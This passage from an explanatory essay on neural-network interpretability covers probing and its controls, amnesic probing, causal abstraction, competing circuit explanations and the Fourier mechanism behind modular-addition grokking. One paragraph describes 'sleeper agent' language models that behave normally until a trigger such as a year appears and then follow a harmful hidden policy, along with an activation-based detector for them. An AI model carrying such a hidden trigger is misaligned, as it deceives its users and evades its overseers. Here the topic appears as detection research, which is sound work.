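The untrained layer is the most informative baseline because it has as much capacity as ELMo's first layer. The probe still found about 60% of the tree's links in it, and ELMo's training added 17 percentage points. The tree also takes up little of the space, since mapping the vectors to more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, although the full vectors have 768 or 1,024.

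A more powerful probe would almost certainly have parsed better, but Hewitt and Manning accepted lower scores to test the strict claim that one fixed linear map gives the right distance between every pair of words in every sentence. In a few examples with plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb, the map still put the subject and verb close together. It also made mistakes that no parser would make, such as linking "the" to a verb.

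So a competence theory that linguists wrote without any network in mind describes the geometry of these activations fairly well. This is about what one would expect on Clark's Newtonian account. But the experiment did not alter the activations, so it does not establish whether BERT's predictions depend on the tree.

### What the probe learns for itself

If activations identify each word, a probe can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. It will then score well without any grammatical information from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Nobody can predict such tags from grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined

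selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and compared several probes on the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

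The large hidden layer added only 0.1 points on real tags but more than 21 on random ones. When the same kind of probe had to find the word each word depends on, it scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

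Researchers still use random tags, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but the method has critics. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the control task easy and unlike natural language, because pure memorising works best on it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 94% on real tags and 74% on random ones. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although another test had indicated that it was the least able to learn a task on its own.

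That paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe. The objection seems right, because a random tag depends only on the word it is assigned to, and activations do carry information about which word is present. Selectivity is therefore most trustworthy for comparing probes on the same activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how briefly one can describe the labels to someone who already has the activations. The description is shorter when one rule covers thousands of words than when every word needs its own entry.

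### Information that the network does not use

Even a probe that reads a property directly from the activations cannot establish that the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed these networks for tense with a balanced set of sentences, in which guessing would be right half the time.

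A probe reached 82.8% accuracy on one of the networks, which averages its activations over the words of a sentence, and 82.9% on a network of the same design trained on an equally large ordinary sample. The probe could not have relied on memorised verbs, because its training and test sentences used different ones.

Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had already been trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead and trained on the ordinary sentence pairs, probe accuracy for the averaging network was only 61%. Yet even networks that started from random vectors encoded properties they did not need, including some in artificial tasks that were pure noise.

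To find out whether a network uses a property, one can remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe on BERT's final layer, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none could beat guessing the most common label. For a property with two values, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one round of removal as

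new h = h − (h·w / w·w) w

where w is the probe's direction. In the five-word example, w is (1, −1). Removing it moves both "boy" and "chase" to (0.5, 0.5), and moves "girl", "rock" and "sleep" to (0.55, 0.55). No probe can now tell the nouns from the verbs. But the procedure has also erased the difference between "girl" and "rock", which the network may need for something else.

Because removal always does some damage of this kind, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

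| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removing the property | Words correct after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
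| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The best evidence that the network uses the information is for part of speech. When the experimenters gave the 12 tags back to the damaged network and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the missing tags account for the damage. The evidence for dependency links is much weaker, because removing 738 of the vector's 768 directions leaves very little of it, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm.

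Probes could easily find phrase boundaries in BERT's activations, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction at all when BERT could see the word it was predicting. In BERT's training, the words to be predicted are mostly hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. Removing information about the starts of phrases lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about the ends lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than random removal did. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries.

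Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much harm removal did, though six cases are too few to rule out a relationship. Barez and colleagues caution that the network may use the information even if removing it does no harm, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer in another way.

Neuroscientists have found a similar gap in people. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people would categorise it.

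### When an activation pattern counts as a representation

When a probe succeeds, researchers often say that the network "represents" the property. In 1981 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland distinguished two kinds of content that an internal state might have, and Clark builds on the distinction in *Dealing in Futures*. Assigning translational content means translating between a whole system of internal states and a public language. Calibrational content requires only that a state repeatedly and reliably indicate some feature of the system's surroundings, as a certain height of alcohol in a thermometer indicates 0°C. Clark expected that researchers would have to interpret the parts of a network in this second way, since networks seem to contain no sentence-like code to translate.

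A probe that generalises and passes its controls is good evidence that activations have calibrational content, meaning that they reliably correlate with some property. But such correlations are common, and one state can correlate with several properties. The height of the alcohol in a thermometer indicates the alcohol's volume as well as the temperature, and NETtalk's hidden units indicated both how the mouth forms a vowel and how English spells it. A correlation may also be unnecessary for explaining how a system works. The position of a light switch reliably indicates which way someone last pressed it, but an electrician can explain the lamp without treating the switch as a representation of that press.

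Ramsey (1997), in *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?*, argued that connectionist explanations would lose nothing if people stopped calling hidden units and weights representations. Stich had reported an earlier version of this charge, that such talk is "explanatorily idle", and said he did not know whether it was right. Stich himself complained that Clark and other connectionists made many claims about representation without explaining what they meant by it. He wanted to know which parts of a network represent something, when in training they begin to, whether they can do so to a degree, and when a network misrepresents.

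We can give workable answers to Stich if we require that the network use the information. An investigator can locate the relevant parts by finding where removing the information changes the output. She can repeat the test on copies of the network saved during training and watch the effect grow, which gives a meaning to the idea of representing something by degrees. Errors also become easier to interpret. If a probe reads "plural" where the subject is singular, either the probe has misread the activations or the network has the number wrong. If the network then chooses a plural verb, and correcting the activations corrects the verb, the network misrepresented the subject.

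Ramsey could accept all this and reply that it shows only that the state is a cause, like the light switch. Amnesic probing does not fully answer him, because we can describe its result as "removing these directions lowers accuracy" without mentioning nouns. Labeling a state by what it represents helps explain the network when the label lets us predict something that a list of causes does not. If a state carries the subject's number, changing it should also change a later "it" to "they", even if the investigator found the state by looking only at verbs. Hu and colleagues ask for such predictions when they distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. Interchange interventions, the subject of the next section, can test these predictions.

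### Probes in current language models

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents". These models behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt, and then follow a harmful hidden policy. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector without showing it any trigger or harmful behaviour. They averaged the activations for prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for prompts in which it answers "no".

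The resulting direction separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the high AUROC to activations that differed so much between triggered and normal inputs that many directions would separate them. If they are right, the detector's success is poor evidence that this direction represents danger.

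*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) combines probes with interventions on two open-weight models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers copied internal states from a model's written reasoning into another run and trained probes to predict which states would recover the answer. Earlier states succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state came from.

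To exclude this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, and all 50 real probes beat their controls at the layers the study focuses on. Giving each word a random tag would not have revealed this shortcut, so designing a good control requires knowing which shortcuts a probe might use. The labels also record the effect of an intervention, which ties the probe to something the model does.

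In a survey published the same month, Barez and colleagues propose standards for all probing studies. They want researchers to report a control task, use the simplest adequate probe, show results for every layer as well as the best one, and repeat the work with different random seeds and data. Researchers should also distinguish between information a model encodes and information it uses, and support any claim of use with an intervention. The survey considers probes suitable for generating hypotheses and for auditing a model for sensitive information, but not for judging whether the model is safe. A probe's result can be a reason to investigate a model, but a low score cannot rule out a problem because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot read.

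### What the labels leave out

A probe can find only the properties its user thought to label. Penn Treebank trees reflect linguists' decisions about which word in a phrase depends on which, and Hewitt and Manning admit that some of these decisions are somewhat arbitrary. They chose to predict distances partly because a network could then differ from the linguists on such details and still match most of the tree. Shai and colleagues found their fractal only because they had used a theory of prediction to work out which belief to assign to each input. If a network divides up its task in a way that no theorist has thought of, every probe may do moderately well, but none will reveal the division.

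Clark expected some of a network's contents to be "inward-looking", that is, about other parts of the same system. His example is a simulation by Nolfi and Parisi of organisms that each had two linked networks. One network generated training signals for the other, which learned to steer towards food. After about 200 generations of selection, the organisms ate very successfully. But when the experimenters randomised the learning network's starting weights, the organisms failed to learn anything useful, because the network that generated the training signals had evolved to suit the original weights. An investigator who probed for the angle and distance of the food, the obvious labels for this task, would not have discovered that the two networks were matched in this way.

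## Changing the network to test a proposed algorithm

An experimenter can replace one of a network's internal states with another of her choosing, rather than erase information as in amnesic probing. If she is testing a particular algorithm, she can work out beforehand what the network should then answer.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) with an imagined network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The network might add x and y first and then z, as a person probably would, or start with y and z, or combine all three at once. Its answers would be the same in each case. Suppose an investigator suspects that a certain group of hidden units holds x + y.

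### Removing a part

She could begin with ablation. Zero ablation sets the units' activations to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces them with the activations from an unrelated input. If the totals are then wrong, the network relies on those units. But the totals would also be wrong if the units held y + z, or x alone.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this kind of experiment on a machine whose workings they already knew. The MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, has 3,510 transistors, and a simulation of it is accurate enough to run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled the simulated transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference,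 while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Other transistors were needed for some games but not the rest, so a naive experimenter might conclude that one of them was specifically responsible for Donkey Kong.

The chip's transistors make up simple devices such as adders, not parts dedicated to particular games. Which games fail when a transistor is disabled depends on how each game uses those devices. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one sum. A language model writing an essay is more like a chip running a game, so if disabling part of the model stops it from writing sonnets, that part is not necessarily specific to sonnets.

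Language models add a complication that the chip does not have. *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 study of factual recall, found that when experimenters knocked out one attention layer, another layer's effect increased to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads. They started with a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the network's score for the correct next token, and defined

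self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In tests of Pythia-1B, one of a family of open language models, on a million tokens of its training text, later parts of the network often made up for some of the lost score. The amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

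Some of this self-repair comes from rescaling. Before computing its scores, the network rescales the residual stream vector according to its length. Removing a useful head usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, including other heads' contributions to the same prediction. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. How often this happens depends on the ablation method. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, the rescaling amplified the rest of the vector 91% of the time with resample ablation and every time with zero ablation.

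A part may matter even if removing it does little harm, and any harm does not show what the part was doing. Hu and colleagues describe this second problem as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its causal role is the operation it performs. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive the region's signals, which makes the region seem more essential to singing than it is.

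### Swapping in a state from another input

An interchange intervention directly tests whether certain units play a proposed role. The investigator runs the network on one input, the source, and records those units' activations. She then runs it on another input, the base, replaces the same units' activations with the recorded ones, and lets the rest of the network run as usual.

Geiger and colleagues use 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source. If the units hold x + y, the swap replaces 3 with 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. But the answer would also be 12 if the units held x + z or y + z, because each source number is three more than its counterpart. A source such as 4, 6, 9 gives a different answer for each of the three sums.

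| What the units hold | Answer with source 4, 5, 6 | Answer with source 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 10 |
| z | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The last row includes the case in which a probe can read x + y from the units but no later unit uses it.

Resample ablation and interchange interventions both replace some of a network's activations with activations from another input. Investigators use resample ablation to check whether the network loses its original answer, and interchange interventions to check whether it switches to a specific new one.

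With language models, researchers usually call the procedure activation patching. A common test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean run on the original sentence, a corrupt run on a version without the information that determines the answer, and a third run in which the experimenter moves a single component's activation between the two. Putting a corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient. The results can differ if, for example, two heads each supply the name on their own, because corrupting either one leaves the answer unchanged while restoring either one brings it back.

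### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction generalises the three-number test. It treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, in which each variable depends on earlier ones and an experimenter can set any variable by hand. The simplest version matches each of the algorithm's variables to a separate group of units in the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every intervention on the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the algorithm's output as the corresponding intervention on the units has on the network's output.

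A trained network rarely passes such a strict test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree / all swaps tested

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, from 2021, illustrates how interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) differs from ordinary accuracy. It describes a tiny network that computes whether two values are both true and is right on all four possible inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, and there are 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. Six of them give the wrong result, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. The network therefore does not quite reach its correct answers in the way the algorithm describes.

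A network may also spread x + y over many units that help represent other things. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, therefore swap only part of the activation vector:

new activations = base activations − their part along chosen directions + the source activations' part along those directions

A method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the directions for which the swaps best match the algorithm.

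### A competence theory as a hypothesis

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two strategies for explaining a network. The "where-then-what" strategy is to look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. The "what-then-where" strategy is to propose an algorithm and then search the network for places where the algorithm's variables might be.

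Like classical cognitive science, the "what-then-where" strategy begins with an account of the task, but that account can now fail a test against the network. Clark thought it illegitimate to assume the theorist's units. Here they are part of the hypothesis, and a low IIA is evidence against them.

Geiger and colleagues tested a theory of this kind called natural logic, a set of rules for determining how two sentences are related from the relations between their parts. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". They trained a network based on BERT and an older type of recurrent network on sentence pairs that a program had labelled by these rules. The BERT network got 88% of new pairs right, and the recurrent network got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed the causal structure of the rules and that the recurrent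 network did not. This is good evidence that the structure helps explain the BERT network's success. But the experimenters had also trained both networks to label the relations between matching phrases, which are the rules' intermediate steps, so the task may have encouraged the structure.

Pîslar and colleagues carried out the three-number experiment on a real network, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They first trained it until it perfectly added any three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, the results of the swaps fitted the hypothesis that x, y and z were still separate. By layer 11, they fitted only the total. In between, x + y fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so z cannot affect what it computes at y. But x + y never fitted perfectly, and the change from separate numbers to a total was gradual.

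The hypothesis that a layer holds the total got a perfect IIA at every layer, even the early ones, where the network had not yet added anything. That is because swapping in all the relevant information from the source makes the network give the source's answer, whatever form the information is in. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model because it doesn't describe how the network adds. A perfect IIA is strong evidence for an algorithm only if the algorithm could easily have failed the test.

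They then allowed different algorithms for different inputs. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated 64 logical expressions. No single algorithm accounted for more than half of the expressions at perfect IIA, but one combination accounted for 88%. Some improvement was inevitable, because the procedure first assigns the best algorithm all the inputs it fits and then assigns some of the rest to other algorithms. The combination would be more convincing if someone could predict which inputs the network treats differently.

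### Thousands of explanations for nine units

Méloux and colleagues asked whether either strategy leads to a unique explanation. They chose a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

For the circuit-first strategy, they listed every possible circuit, ran each one without the rest of the network, and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then found which ways of labeling each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, were consistent with the activations. For the algorithm-first strategy, they took logical formulas for XOR and tried to match their intermediate steps to groups of units, accepting only matches with perfect IIA. They did this with two formulas on the first network and 56 on another network of the same size.

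| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Consistent interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tested | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas that fitted perfectly | 2 | 4 |

The two formulas fitted the first network in 159 different ways. In one of the four ways they fitted the second, the network checks whether both inputs are 1 and whether both are 0, and outputs 1 if neither is true. This closely resembles a design a theorist might build by hand.

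The interpretations disagree less than the counts suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and some of them differ only in how they label the same unit. One hidden unit's activation is low when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when exactly one is 1. The unit can be labeled "not both" if the threshold between "off" and "on" is just above the lowest level, or the final answer if the threshold is just below the highest. Describing the activation with three levels would make this choice unnecessary. Other interpretations differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination of inputs it never receives.

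Even so, different circuits and different formulas also passed the tests, and larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation, and the circuit counts are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

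When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then stopped changing significantly. This offers some hope for language models, which learn many tasks, but they are also vastly larger. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

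They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them help people predict or control the network. Circuit size would be a poor way to choose among them, since one extra unit is little reason to reject an entirely different explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) holds that a network does have a unique underlying explanation. It distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer.

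Méloux and colleagues tested circuits only by their behaviour, so the stricter standard might well eliminate many of the 85 they found. It would help less in choosing between two labels for the same activations.

### When the map does the work

To match an algorithm to a network, an investigator needs a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. Suppose a layer of the adding network holds x, y and z on three separate units. She can define a direction that combines the first two units equally and label it x + y. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 6, 9 as the source, replacing the base's value along that direction with the source's changes the units to 4.5, 5.5 and 3. The later layers add these and output 13, as the hypothesis predicts, even though the network had not yet added anything and the sum x + y came from her map.

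Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that performs it. The theorem concerns interventions that insert states produced by other inputs, as interchange interventions do, and makes five assumptions:

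- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, if a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute from them whatever the algorithm needs. After the swap, it can produce activations that make the later layers output the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires perfect information about the network.

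Sutter and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent can find such maps in practice. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and judged whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, IIA for the natural algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stopped representing the two comparisons separately. With more flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps reached over 80% even on a network with random weights. For an algorithm that merely copied the first item, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to the maps still not being powerful enough.

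The same was true of the sentences about who gave what to whom. Of the four sizes of Pythia model tested, only the two larger learned the task. Yet flexible maps aligned the algorithm with all four, and did so perfectly before any training. The untrained networks could not do the task, so the theorem does not cover them. The alignment must have come largely from what the maps had learned.

One control did reveal the problem with the maps. The IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training sentences. Powerful probes have a similar problem because they can learn a task themselves, and testing on material not used in training helps in both cases.

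*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a 2025 philosophy paper, accepts that every network implements every algorithm if the maps are unconstrained, and connects this result to an older debate. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a naive definition, computation is trivially easy to find in physical systems. Philosophers had expected to avoid this problem by requiring a system to have the right causes and effects as well as the right sequence of states. The theorem shows that causal requirements are not enough unless the maps are also limited.

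The usual limit is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. In the largest Pythia model they tested, linear maps approached perfect IIA only after training, roughly as the model learned the task, which seems to favour using linear maps. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify this intuition, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself. The adding example also shows that a linear map can perform part of the computation itself. Allowing only linear maps can also miss real structure, as it would in the hand-built transformer that predicts a sequence perfectly without arranging its belief states linearly.

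### Different circuits in the same language model

Language models are too big to search exhaustively, but studies from 2026 have also found several explanations for the same behavior in them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports faithful, sparse circuits for the same task that barely overlapped. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high.

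Two circuits can look different but do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task, in which a model sees A B C D and later A B C, and should continue with D. They divided the tokens into four bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed sample as a fifth condition. A program searched for circuits by repeatedly removing connections that had little effect. They ran the search three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

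The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections, but the evidence suggests that the models copy rare and common tokens in the same way. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between the bands also worked. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search had chosen among equivalent connections, with small differences between tokens determining which ones it chose.

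A test that finds no difference may be too weak. To check, they trained small transformers to follow two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. In six of these, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same circuit tests detected the difference. They also found that a common shortcut can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The shortcut is to keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, not just the connections that the search selected.

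*Explanation Multiplicity*, also from 2026, compared circuits produced by different but defensible choices of analysis and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. The method of analysis can therefore affect what a circuit does as well as which connections it contains, so each circuit is worth testing under the conditions that produced the others.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, look for a way to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They make many variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then measure how well a linear map turns one variant's activations into another's. If the two networks share an algorithm, variants of different networks should be about as similar as variants of the same network.

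They tried this on transformers built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted duplicates, with 100 variants of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting designs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting designs, although all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. In tests on the sentences about John and Mary, the method also distinguished GPT-2 models from Pythia models, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits. The method could save investigators from having to explain a large model if a small one works the same way. But it needs a reliable account of which parts don't matter, and it assumes that linear similarity is the right kind to measure.

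### From single parts to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose principles for using experiments like these to explain a mechanism. Investigators should check how much a result depends on how it was measured, and treat the choice to study neurons, directions or circuits as a hypothesis. After showing that a network uses some information, they should say what operation a part performs, and predict which later quantities will change and which will not. They should then test how the parts depend on one another, and look for what stays the same across inputs, training runs and model sizes, which may be an algorithm even when the parts that carry it out vary.

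Their example of testing how parts depend on one another comes from mice. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts the movement. Each half might maintain the plan alone, or it might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the wait was over. Either half could therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other.

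A similar experiment would help investigators study self-repair in language models. If ablating one attention head does little harm, the investigator can ablate it together with the heads she suspects of compensating. Much greater harm would suggest that the heads compensate for one another, and she could then use interchange interventions to test whether they carry the same information.

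## One task worked out in full: modular addition

Researchers have explained how networks do modular addition, or clock arithmetic, more fully than almost any other task networks have learned. Adding a and b modulo n means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by n, so 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. The competence theory is simply to add the numbers and subtract n if the total is n or more.

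Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. Each number has its own input unit, as each person does in Hinton's family trees network. This coding doesn't indicate that 5 comes after 4 or that numbers have digits, so the task amounts to filling the gaps in a table of arbitrary symbols.

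Early in training, the network got every training pair right but did badly on the held-out pairs, as it would if it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalisation grokking.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns addition into rotation. Suppose the numbers 0 to 6 sit evenly around a circle, each about 51.4° from the next. Then 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°, which add up to 462.9°. Removing a full turn, which is equivalent to subtracting 7, leaves 102.9°, the position of 2.

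The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It can get the coordinates for the sum by multiplying:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is the angle between one number and the next. For 5 and 4, the first line gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43), or −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°.

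Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the circle are not far behind, at 0.62. More circles help. On a circle of frequency k, each number is k sevenths of a turn from the next, so different numbers are neighbours. The network adds up the scores from all its circles. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, they are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
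|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| All three | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The right answer's lead over the runner-up grows from 0.38 with one circle to 1.60 with two and 3.50 with three. There are three different frequencies modulo 7 and 56 modulo 113, because the rest give mirror images of the same circles.

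The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They found these by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to the vectors the network had learned for the 113 numbers. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a short formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores.

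The evidence so far is of the same kind as a successful probe. Nanda and colleagues then altered the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden activations that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. Replacing the 433 hidden units with their formulas did not change the network's accuracy. These tests are strong evidence for the circles and for how the network reads off its answer. They are weaker evidence about which part of the network does the multiplying, which was later disputed.

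*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, published in 2025, describes the same method in a recurrent network. Interventions on that network's weights likewise linked the frequencies to its accuracy.

### What was happening before the sudden improvement

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. At each stage of training, they removed the five frequencies and measured how well the network did on its training pairs. They also kept only those frequencies and measured how well it did on all pairs.

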